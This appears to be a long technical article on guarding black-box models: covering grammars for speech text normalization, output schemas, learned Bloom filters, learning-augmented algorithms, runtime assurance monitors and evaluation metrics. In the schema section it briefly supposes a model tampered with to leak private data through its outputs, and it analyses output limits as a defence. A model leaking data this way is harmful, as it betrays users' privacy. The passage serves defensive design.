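Sproat and Jaitly tested the filter on a network trained on 11.4 million English tokens, about as many as a small team could label by hand in a few weeks. The network turned "2 mA" into "2 megaamperes", a billion times too large, and the filter corrected it to "2 milliamperes". They did not try the filter on the network that had produced "two million liters", but the same rules exclude that reading.

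| Test | Expressions | Correct without filter | Correct with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures in the ordinary test | 142 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Money in the ordinary test | 36 | 97.2% | 100% |
| Measures in a test rich in them | 979 | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Money in the same test | 312 | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Measures absent from the training data | 863 | 96.1% | 97.9% |
| Money absent from the training data | 471 | 95.5% | 95.5% |

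Most of the remaining errors occurred where the rules did not match the input, so the software ran the model without restrictions. The rules missed "7000 hg" because the list of units lacked the hectogram, and "600 billion kWh" because they did not allow for "billion" written as a word. Programmers are most likely to forget unusual expressions, which are also where the model is least reliable.

The filter sometimes failed even when the rules matched. The system still misread three amounts in Indian rupees, for example reading "Rs.149" as "six". Sproat and Jaitly think the network probably produced no candidate containing the right reading. They suggest overriding the network completely for such expressions.

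In Russian, the filter lowered the score on unfamiliar measures from 87.7% to 85.6%. But in 34 of the 50 cases it apparently made worse, the reference answer was wrong because Kestrel had recorded silence for a valid measure. The filter clearly helped in another 67 cases, for example by changing "ten kiloliters" to "ten kilonewtons".

### Learning the rules, and reversing the roles

Writing a grammar for each language still takes time, so Zhang and colleagues had a program learn most of it from examples. To learn number names, it needs the basic number words and about 300 longer numbers. The French for 97 is *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, literally "four twenty ten seven". The program tries different ways of adding and multiplying these values:

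- 4 + 20 + 10 + 7 = 41
- 4 + 20 + 10 × 7 = 94
- 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 = 97

Only the last gives the right total, so the program learns that *quatre* multiplies *vingt*. For dates and measures, it extracts patterns such as month + "the" + day + year, and keeps those that occur at least 50 times.

They tested this grammar on about a million tokens of newer English text. The table covers only the tokens that the network read differently with and without the grammar.

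| Kind of expression | Errors without the grammar | Errors with the grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | 453 | 75 |
| Whole numbers | 49 | 15 |
| Dates | 24 | 4 |
| Money | 18 | 4 |

The network did badly on measures partly because "5 kilograms" was a single token in the newer data, a format that was rare in the network's training data. The grammar did not depend on how often the format had appeared. Many of the 75 remaining errors were harmless, such as "forty five minute" for "45 minutes", which the network alone had turned into "forty five millimeters". In the only unrecoverable error, the system read "4 kg" as "four grams", apparently because the program had learned a wrong rule. People therefore need to check learned rules too, and can delete a wrong one.

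Zhang and colleagues also found that the filter can distort the choice among permitted readings. Suppose that for "123" the network gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 each. It then gives the first reading a 0.5 probability of ending there, since a fourth digit might follow, and the second a 0.9 probability. The complete readings have probabilities of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the second wins. If the software removes the forbidden words first and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, ending has a probability of 1 for both readings, and they tie. If the network was trained without the grammar, the software should therefore calculate the probabilities before removing forbidden words.

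The network with its grammar made real errors on 0.28% of 540,000 tokens that people had checked and corrected, compared with an estimated 0.67% for Kestrel. But the network was not clearly safer, because where the grammar did not apply it still made mistakes that Kestrel never would, such as reading "but" as "Sunday".

*Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization* (Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg, 2022), from the chip maker NVIDIA, reverses the roles of rules and model. The rules generate the possible readings, and a language model only ranks them. For "The train leaves on 1/4", the rules produce "January fourth", "one quarter" and "one divided by four". The system hides parts of each candidate sentence in turn and measures how well the language model, BERT, can predict them from the rest. It then chooses the sentence with the best average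 score.

When the rules don't cover an expression, the Google design places no limit on the network's output. NVIDIA's design leaves the expression partly unconverted, so "75F" becomes "seventy five F". That sounds clumsy, but a listener can still work out the temperature.

| Test set | Sentences | Rules alone | Neural model alone | Rules with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous expressions | 231 | 68.8% | 55.4% | 94.4% |
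| Google's Wikipedia data | 7,551 | 97.3% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Audiobooks | 7,677 | 98.7% | 90.4% | 99.0% |

The neural model did best on the Wikipedia data, but it had the advantage of training on 800,000 sentences from the same collection. It fell well behind on audiobooks. The NVIDIA team compiled the ambiguous set to test the problem their design addresses, so the large margin on that set is weak evidence of how the design performs on everyday text. Ranking also introduces errors, such as reading "Henry III" as "Henry three".

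### Whether newer models still need the rules

In 2022, Sproat challenged researchers to build a purely neural system free of unrecoverable errors. The three designers of NVIDIA's ranking system and three colleagues replied that such errors were already rare. In *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023), Zhang, Bartley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 sample normalizations, generated 20 answers for each sentence and took the most common one. Over 7,551 sentences, they counted 108 errors for GPT-4 and 174 for Kestrel, so GPT-4 made about 40% fewer.

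Of those errors, nine of GPT-4's were unrecoverable and one of Kestrel's was. For example, GPT-4 read the catalogue number "cd 004913" as "c d four zero four nine one three", while Kestrel read "9/11" as "nine elevenths". At these rates, a service that reads a million sentences would make about 1,200 unrecoverable errors with GPT-4 and 130 with Kestrel, although one error is too few to estimate Kestrel's rate reliably. The team also looked for Kestrel's errors only in sentences where it disagreed with GPT-4, so they may have missed some. They concluded that output constraints like those in hybrid systems could remove the last unrecoverable errors, so they did not really reject written rules.

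Sproat has since conceded part of the argument. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages with different systems of number names, so that no model could have seen them in training. They gave each model a few dozen examples per language and tested it on 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in four of the languages, and its apparent errors in the other two exposed a bug in the hand-written grammar that supplied the answers. They consider the problem of reading number names practically solved.

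Number names are only part of normalization. The experiment did not cover units, dates or ambiguous expressions like "1/4", so it does not show whether a current model would ever misread "2 mA". However, it weakens the claim that neural networks cannot learn number-name systems at all, and it shows that hand-written rules can also be wrong.

Developers kept writing new rule systems in 2026, partly because of cost and speed. *VietNormalizer* (2026), a rule-based library for Vietnamese, reports processing times of microseconds per utterance, compared with tens to hundreds of milliseconds for neural taggers on an ordinary processor. *Ready to Speak* (2026) found that running a language-model normalizer on a chatbot's answer doubled the total time, and proposes training the chatbot to write text that can be read aloud as it is.

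Accuracy is also still a reason to use rules. *Tha* (Yath, 2026) uses them for Khmer, the language of Cambodia, citing occasional unrecoverable errors in neural systems. Its rules give every digit a spoken form. On Google's test suite, Tha matched the reference on all 274 whole numbers, apart from one spelling variant.

For the dataset *CoSE-E* (2026), developers divided the work between a fixed script, which spelled out phone numbers and long digit strings, and a language model, which then handled abbreviations and symbols. The speech system *TontaubeV1* (2026) includes a small language model for normalization. Its developers warn that this model may alter the wording. Programs that need exact control can bypass it and supply the spoken words themselves.

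Some newer speech systems have only a very simple normalization stage, or none. King calls the text processing in recently deployed commercial systems a "backwards step", because they make errors that the previous generation did not. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) tested six speech models on 1,375 Chinese and English cases containing dates, prices, codes, formulas and similar expressions, with another AI model judging the results from automatic transcripts. The best model, the paper's own, read 65.7% of the English cases and 68.7% of the Chinese ones correctly. The cases were deliberately hard, so the error rate on ordinary text would be much lower.

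Reeve reports in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* that the speech company ElevenLabs made its commercial model much better at numbers and symbols. According to the cloud company DigitalOcean, the overall error rate on ElevenLabs' internal benchmark fell from 15.3% to 4.9%. Earlier errors included reading phone numbers as huge integers and sports scores as subtractions.

How much a speech model needs normalization depends heavily on its training. In *Alania-2*, Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) tested their Turkish model on 96 sentences with digits. The speech kept all the critical details, such as amounts and dates, for 86 sentences when a rule-based normalizer was used, but for none when the model was given raw text. The model had been trained on normalized text, which contained almost no digits. VoxCPM2, a larger model with the same basic design, handled raw text much better.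 In a separate test on number-heavy prompts, its character error rate was 7.7% with raw text and 5.5% with normalized text.

A covering grammar can't be used without a normalization stage. The grammar compares spoken words, written out as text, with a list, but a model that goes straight from written text to sound never writes those words out. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues saw little hope of correcting such a system except by adding training examples.

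Keeping the normalization stage does not guarantee correct audio either. In the Turkish test, 10 of the 96 sentences lost a critical detail even with normalization, although the speech recogniser that transcribed the audio may have caused some of those losses. A covering grammar can ensure that "two kilograms" reaches the acoustic model, which may still pronounce it unclearly. Rules about words also cannot control whose voice speaks them, which matters for voice cloning.

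### From covering grammars to menus and schemas

The same method works outside speech. Google's Smart Reply, introduced in 2015 and later added to Gmail, suggested short answers to emails. An early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in reply to work messages. In the released version, the model could choose only from a fixed set of replies. The software arranged these replies as a tree of words, and the model scored only continuations that stayed on the tree, much as in the "two kilograms" example.

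A schema is less restrictive than a fixed list of outputs. It specifies the fields an output must contain and the type of value each can hold. An accounting program might require an amount from 0 to 999,999 and a currency code that is GBP, EUR or USD. As a language model writes its answer, the surrounding code blocks every token that would violate the schema, so the next program can always parse the result.

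Limiting the options also limits how much information an output can carry. Identifying one of 2^k options takes k yes-or-no answers, so a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Output | Number of options | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| "Two kilogram" or "two kilograms" | 2 | 1 bit |
| One reply from a menu of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Any two words from a vocabulary of 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 20 bits |
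| The amount and currency above | 3,000,000 | about 21.5 bits |

This limit is useful if someone has tampered with the model, for instance to leak private data through its answers. A model that can only choose between "kilogram" and "kilograms" would need at least 1,000 outputs to leak 125 bytes. Adding a free-text "comments" field to the schema would remove most of this protection, because even a short comment can hold a password.

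A model restricted to a one-bit output can still cause serious harm. Its choice between "approve" and "reject" may decide whether a bank transfers a customer's savings. For such decisions, the surrounding code needs safeguards besides the output limit, such as a fallback to a simpler, trusted method.

A covering grammar can be stricter than a menu or schema because it builds a new list for each input. If an invoice says "£900", the accounting schema accepts both 900 EUR and 900 GBP, because both have the right form. A covering grammar builds its list from the "£", so the list excludes euros. Developers can get the same protection for the invoice by writing a rule that compares the currency code with the symbol in the original. This is possible only because "£" has a limited set of meanings that someone can write down, and there is no comparable list of correct summaries for a report.

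Even a good covering grammar cannot exclude a wrong reading that would be right in another context. "The train leaves on 1/4" means 4 January to an American and 1 April to a British reader. A grammar for both countries has to permit both dates, so if the model picks the wrong one, the passenger hears a clear, grammatical sentence with the wrong date and could miss the train. A rule that checks the user's country could remove one of the dates, but it would fail for an American reading a British timetable.

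## Guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs

A covering grammar limits which words a speech model can produce, but the model may still pick the wrong date when the grammar permits two. Other designs guarantee a specific property even if the model is wrong every time. The guarantee is always narrower than "every answer is right". It might be that a bill never exceeds three times the lowest possible one, or that a drone never hits a building.

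### Storing everything the model misses

A Bloom filter is a compact test of whether an item is in a set. A browser could use one to check web addresses against a list of a million dangerous ones without storing the addresses. The filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. For each address on the list, several hash functions, which turn text into seemingly random numbers, pick positions in the row, and the program sets the bits there to 1. To test an address, the program works out its positions in the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the address is not on the list, because the bits of a listed address are always 1. The filter therefore never misses a listed address. If all the bits are 1, the address is probably on the list, but other addresses may have set the same bits by chance, which causes a false alarm.

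Fewer false alarms require more bits. For a false-alarm rate p, a well-designed filter needs about 1.44 × log₂(1/p) bits per item. At 1%, that is 9.6 bits, so a million addresses take 1.2 MB.

A learned Bloom filter is meant to save space by running a model before a smaller conventional filter, called the backup. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) analyses this design, which an earlier paper on learned index structures proposed. The model gives each address a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports the address as listed. Otherwise it checks the backup. When developers build the system, they run the model on every listed address and add those that score below the threshold to the backup. Every listed address therefore either reaches the threshold or is in the backup.

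This reasoning doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the model scored every address at 0, the backup would hold the whole list, which would waste space but miss nothing. If it scored every address at 1, the program would flag every address, which would be useless but would still miss nothing.

The guarantee holds only if the model gives each address the same score in use as it did when the developers built the backup, so developers who retrain the model have to rebuild the backup too. Even a rounding difference between two kinds of processor could push a listed address's score below the threshold, and then neither the model nor the backup would catch it.

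Suppose the model misses half of the million addresses and raises false alarms on 0.5% of unlisted ones.

| | Standard filter | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses in the conventional part | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| False alarms from the model | – | 0.5% |
| False alarms from the conventional part | 1% | 0.5% |
| Overall false alarms | 1% | 0.5% + 99.5% × 0.5% ≈ 1% |
| Bits per stored address | 9.6 | 11.0 |
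| Size of the conventional part | 9.6 million bits | 5.5 million bits |

The difference is 4.1 million bits, so the design saves space only if the model is smaller than about 0.5 MB. Firefox's 17 MB English-to-Portuguese translation model is more than 30 times that size. With a billion addresses, the limit would be about 500 MB, provided the model still recognised half of them at the same false-alarm rate.

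The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the guarantee against missed items. In a standard filter, the rate is nearly the same for any set of queries chosen without knowledge of the hash functions. In a learned filter, it depends on the queries. Mitzenmacher gives the example of a set of 1,000 numbers below a million, half of which lie between 1,000 and 2,000. The model learns to classify every number in that band as a member. When queries are spread over the whole million, few fall in the band, and Mitzenmacher puts the overall false-alarm rate at 0.04%. When they are all below 100,000, the share that falls in the band is ten times as large, and he puts the rate at 0.22%. Counting the roughly 500 non-members in the band directly gives higher rates, about 0.07% and 0.52%, but the increase has the same cause.

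A test can still predict the false-alarm rate if the test queries come from the same source as the later ones. With a million random test queries, there is less than one chance in a thousand that the measured rate is off by more than 0.2 percentage points. But queries change. For a list of dangerous addresses, Mitzenmacher expects many harmless queries to resemble the listed addresses, and the model is most likely to raise false alarms on those queries.

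His improvement, called sandwiching, adds another conventional filter in front of the model. The model above wrongly flags 0.5% of unlisted addresses, so no backup, however large, can bring the overall rate below 0.5%. A front filter with a false-alarm rate of 10% stops 90% of unlisted addresses before they reach the model, which lowers the overall rate to about 0.1%. The two conventional filters then need 10.3 million bits, compared with 14.4 million for a standard filter at 0.1%. The front filter also limits the damage from a bad model. Even if the model flags every address, only about 10% of unlisted addresses cause false alarms, as long as nobody chose the addresses by studying the hash functions.

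### Using a forecast without depending on it

The same approach works for decisions that depend on an unknown future. In *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024) judge a method by the ratio of its cost to the lowest cost possible with knowledge of the future. Consistency is the worst ratio when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is the worst ratio whatever the forecast.

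In the ski rental problem, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, but doesn't know how many days the skiing will last. A company that can rent cloud servers or buy its own machines has a similar choice. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. At worst, the skier pays 199 when 100 would have been enough, just under twice the minimum.

A skier who trusts the forecast buys on the first day if it predicts 100 days or more, and otherwise keeps renting. This is ideal when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 10 days and the skiing lasts 1,000, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and the ratio between the two costs grows with every further day.

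Kumar and colleagues fix this by adding a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the forecast. If the forecast is at least 100 days, the skier buys at the start of day 100λ. Otherwise, the skier buys at the start of day 100/λ. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 or day 200.

| Forecast | Actual days | Skier pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
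| 100 or more | 300 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
| 100 or more | 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| Under 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 1 |
| Under 100 | 300 | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

Consistency is at most 1 + λ and robustness at most 1 + 1/λ, which gives bounds of 1.5 and 3 for λ = 0.5. The robustness bound holds for any forecast because the forecast only selects one of two purchase days, so predicting a billion days has the same effect as predicting 100.

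The worst case of 3 is worse than the 2 the skier could guarantee without any model. Suppose the season always lasts 300 days. The skier pays 149 after a correct forecast, 299 after a wrong one and 199 when using the rule without a forecast. The forecast therefore has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to save money on average. A smaller λ puts more trust in the forecast. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 1.1 when the forecast is correct and 11 in the worst case. Setting λ = 1 gives the original rule, which ignores the forecast.

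Choosing the purchase day at random lowers the average cost. For the same price and λ = 0.5, the bounds on the expected ratio are about 1.27 and 2.61. The 2018 conference version of the paper mistakenly gave a slightly stronger formula for robustness, which yields 2.58 instead of 2.61, and *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) repeated it. Kumar and colleagues later corrected the formula.

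No method can entirely avoid the trade-off. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies forecasts that give a probability for each possible season length. It proves that, for a purchase price b, any method that keeps its extra cost within a constant multiple of √b when the forecast is right risks an extra cost at least on the order of b log b when the forecast is badly wrong.

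A system can also run the model's plan and a trusted method side by side. Kumar and colleagues study a scheduling problem in which a computer must finish many jobs of unknown length with the lowest total waiting time. Giving the jobs equal turns keeps the total to at most twice the minimum. The computer could instead spend 80% of its time on the job with the shortest forecast and 20% on equal turns. If the forecasts are correct, the total is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the minimum. Even if they are useless, the equal turns still proceed at a fifth of full speed, so the total is at most 2/0.2 = 10 times the minimum.

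### Taking over before a machine reaches its limit

A bound on average or total cost does little to prevent a single crash, so engineers of moving machines use runtime assurance, in which a separate program watches the main controller and overrides it when necessary. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS then predicted a crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

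Auto GCAS did not rely on an explanation of why the pilot had stopped flying, so its method also suits a black box. The best-known form of the method, the Simplex architecture, has a main controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simpler and slower controller that engineers have verified as safe, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers can replace the main controller with a newly trained one without redoing the safety proof.

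The monitor has to act before the machine breaks a limit, while the safe controller can still prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states from safe ones. A car heading toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away is in an allowed state because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not in a safe one because no controller can stop it in time.

Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 5 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 2.5 metres per second each second. It needs 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.5 metres before the next check. When the robot is moving at top speed, the monitor must therefore apply the brakes once it is within 5.5 metres of a wall, even if the learned controller was about to brake. If the checks were less frequent, the monitor would have to intervene further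 from the wall.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested such a system in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots. Their drone had three monitored parts and patrolled a simulated city. The first part steered the drone, and its main controller was an off-the-shelf autopilot that sometimes overshot its path at high speed and hit obstacles. The second planned routes using software to which the researchers had deliberately added bugs. The third tracked the battery charge and made the drone land if worst-case power use before the next checks could leave too little charge for landing.

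On a short test course, the drone took 10 seconds with only the unsafe controller, 24 with only the safe one and 14 with the monitor switching between them. In 104 hours of simulated patrols, covering about 1,500 kilometres, a safe controller took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times. The main controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time.

The drone also crashed 34 times because the computer started running the safe controller too late, although the monitor had switched correctly each time. If the 109 successful takeovers do not include these crashes, almost a quarter of all takeovers failed. The proof assumed that every program ran on schedule, but the experiment used an ordinary operating system, which does not guarantee this. In the warehouse, braking 0.3 seconds late could make the robot hit the wall at more than 2 metres per second. Desai and colleagues expect an operating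 system with guaranteed timing to prevent these crashes, but they had not yet tested one. They had also made the task easier by leaving out wind and giving the drone reliable sensors and a map of stationary obstacles.

Sudden switching is unpleasant in a fighter jet, and it prevents a pilot from flying close to a limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called *Guardrails* that mixes the two controllers' commands instead. The backup's share rises smoothly towards 100% as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region. For example, the pilot might command a roll of 40 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace while the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. If the backup's share is 80%, the combined command is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, and the jet stops rolling.

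The team tested Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. They counted all 14 tests, over five flights, as successes. The jet stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The software had kept its commands within the limit, but the jet's controls responded in a more complicated way than the mathematical model assumed. Setting the software's limit below the real one would absorb an error of this size, but a larger error in the model could defeat the guarantee. The flights also tested a human pilot's commands, so they don't show how Guardrails handles a learned controller's mistakes.

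Learned controllers sometimes make unsafe decisions. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026), a controller trained to turn a spacecraft without pointing it at a forbidden part of the sky broke that rule in 2.66% of simulated runs. The paper cites this as a reason to add a safety filter. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the aerospace company Collins built a monitor and a backup planner around a neural network for avoiding other aircraft, and included a deliberately defective network among its test cases. Mathematical analysis of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing showed that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

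Verifying a safe controller in advance can be hard too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to do so. Its backup controller, which can be a neural network, repeatedly generates a complete escape plan, and the monitor simulates each plan before accepting it. If a new plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. The guarantee depends on the simulation and the stored plan, so both controllers can be black boxes.

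### What aviation regulators accept

Commercial aviation requires certain failures to be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues define as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so testing alone cannot demonstrate such a low probability. For conventional software, engineers link each function to a written requirement and test that the program meets it, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. Cofer points out that no weight or layer of a neural network corresponds to a requirement. Engineers also typically check that the tests have exercised every part of the code, but this check is too easy to pass for a neural network because almost any input exercises all of its code.

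The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, rules out relying on traditional design assurance for machine-learning systems. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires the technology to be shown to be safe before aviation uses it. The FAA's 2024 slides on the roadmap separate learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use, and list runtime assurance as a subject for research. An industry standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269-17, already exists. Cofer, in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, used it in a demonstration of a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and the system stayed safe despite defects in the network.

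Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that it wants the amount of evidence to match the risk and how much people rely on the system. Its detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, are still a proposal. A separate concept paper, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), extends its guidance to systems that may operate without a human present. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that requirements for particular areas of aviation are to follow.

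Neither regulator treats a monitor as a general substitute for evidence about the model. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. But EASA accepts that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if something else fully and independently verifies the tool's outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

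### Why translation lacks such a guarantee

All these designs depend on a quick way to check the model's output or on a trusted alternative that works without the model. The learned Bloom filter has both, since developers can run the model on every listed address in advance and store the misses in a conventional filter. The skier has a purchase rule that limits the loss. A robot's monitor can predict a collision with a short physics calculation, and the brakes are a trusted alternative to the learned controller.

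Sometimes a check is enough without a backup method. A program can easily check whether a school timetable puts a teacher in two rooms at once, although finding a good timetable is hard. If a model's timetable fails the check, the program can reject it and request another. This guarantees that the program never publishes a timetable with a clash, but not that it will publish a timetable at all. A school can wait for a timetable, but the monitor on an aircraft in flight needs a backup that works immediately.

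Checking a translation means deciding whether two sentences in different languages have the same meaning, which is about as hard as translating. Comparing the output with a stored answer would reject good translations, because a sentence can be translated correctly in many ways.

Software can check some details. A rule that compares the digits in the source and the translation would catch the error that changed the museum's distance from the station from 350 metres to 530 metres. It would also reject a good translation that rendered *midi* as "12 noon". More seriously, it would accept "Take more than 350 mg" as a translation of *Ne prenez pas plus de 350 mg*, which means "Do not take more than 350 mg".

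Translating the result back into French doesn't guarantee that the translation is correct. If the model turns *L'avocat est arrivé* ("The lawyer has arrived") into "The avocado has arrived", translating that back gives the original sentence, so the check passes. A learned quality score such as COMET can catch mistakes that rules miss, but it is another black box and could be wrong about the same sentences.

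The alternatives to the model are just as incomplete. A skilled human translator is more trustworthy for a medicine leaflet, but can't translate every web page while the reader waits. The older systems with readable phrase tables were fast, but human judges rated their translations lower. A phrasebook of approved sentences works well for railway announcements, but can't translate a sentence that isn't in it. Showing the original text adds no errors, but doesn't help a reader who can't read French.

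Even a perfect fallback needs something to trigger it. Firefox lets readers restore the original of a translated page, but a reader who knows no French has no reason to do so when a mistranslation such as "Take more than 350 mg" appears in fluent English.

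## Testing, monitoring and replacing a model that cannot be read

Developers can measure how often a translation model goes wrong without reading its weights, even though no quick check can confirm that a single translation is right. The French-to-English component has one defined task, so a developer can collect a test set of, say, 2,000 French sentences, run the model on them, score the translations, and release the model only if the score reaches a threshold set in advance.

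### What common scores measure and miss

Speech recognition has the simplest score. Word error rate compares the software's transcript with one made by a person:

(substituted words + inserted words + missing words) ÷ words in the human transcript.

If a patient says "I have some mild pain" and the software writes "I have no mild pain", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. Writing "pains" for "pain" would give the same rate, because the formula weights all errors equally (*Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2026). In a 1,000-word consultation, either mistake adds only 0.1 percentage points. Scores based on similarity of meaning may also miss the change from "some" to "no" (*WER is Unaware*, 2025). *Beyond WER* (2026), a stress test of software that transcribes medical consultations, therefore also counts the consultations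 in which a transcript reverses a negation, for example by turning "no fever" into "fever".

The standard measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings of naturalness on a five-point scale. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) calls it the most reliable measure of speech quality, although it takes a lot of work and needs native speakers. The score is a poor check on whether the words are right, since "two grams" can sound as natural as "two kilograms".

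Because listening tests are slow, developers often use learned models that predict listeners' ratings. *TTSDS2* (2025) compared such measures with listeners' ratings of 20 speech systems. Its own measure had an average correlation of 0.67 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect, and many others were below 0.3. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) found that automatic scores predicted listeners' preferences well when the speech had audible flaws, but no better than chance for clean commercial systems.

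COMET is a widely used measure of translation quality, and Mozilla uses it for Firefox. Its 2022 version compares a translation with the source and a human reference translation. Its developers trained it on human ratings of translations from WMT, an annual machine translation conference.

A release threshold also depends on how large a difference in score must be to reflect a difference that human raters would find. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, estimated this for dozens of measures. For the older measure BLEU, a gap of 3.0 points gave 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference between two systems. Firefox's small English-to-Portuguese model scored 1.8 points below its teacher, so on this estimate the drop alone is weak evidence that readers would notice a difference.

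### How well automatic scores match human judgement

WMT also tests the automatic scorers. Human raters mark the errors in each translation and score it from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"), and the organisers compare these ratings with the automatic ones. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, reproduces the 2026 results for eight language pairs. The best official entry simply prompted Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3.6 Flash for a score.

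| Scorer | Agreement on which system is better | Agreement on single passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF, which counts matching character sequences | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.862 | 0.610 |

The first column is roughly the share of pairs of translation systems that the scorer and the human raters ranked in the same order. The second is a correlation. A scorer that scores one passage too high and the next too low can still rank two systems correctly, because these errors partly cancel out when averaged. In 2025, the best results were 0.849 for systems and 0.558 for single passages, although WMT measured agreement on passages differently that year. Automatic scores are therefore good enough to help choose between two versions of a model, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular medicine leaflet is safe to publish.

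Automatic checks can miss even very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues looked at translations that a human rater had scored below 10. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. The automatic filter that selected systems for human evaluation had flagged no major problem with the systems that produced these translations.

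The table shows how well different scorers found these translations. The F1 score combines the share of bad translations a scorer catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes MetricX-25, the Google Translate team's own measure.

| Scorer | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 39% | 74% |
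| Claude 4 | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| MetricX-25 | 77% | 37% | 49% |
| COMET, 2022 version | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| A control that sees only the English source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

The control scores 76% for Arabic without access to the translation, because bad translations were so common there that flagging everything gives a high score. COMET's 79% is hardly better. The results are also somewhat inflated, since each scorer used the alarm threshold that worked best on the same data. Stronger models have since appeared, as the 2026 results show.

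Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between raters was well below the level researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. When ten annotators scored the same translations for Tencent, the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points out of 100. A developer who wants a dependable threshold needs several raters per sentence, which makes large tests expensive.

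### How many clean tests a rare failure requires

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, every failure rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

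| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the tests cannot establish that. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million tests to lower it to one in a million.

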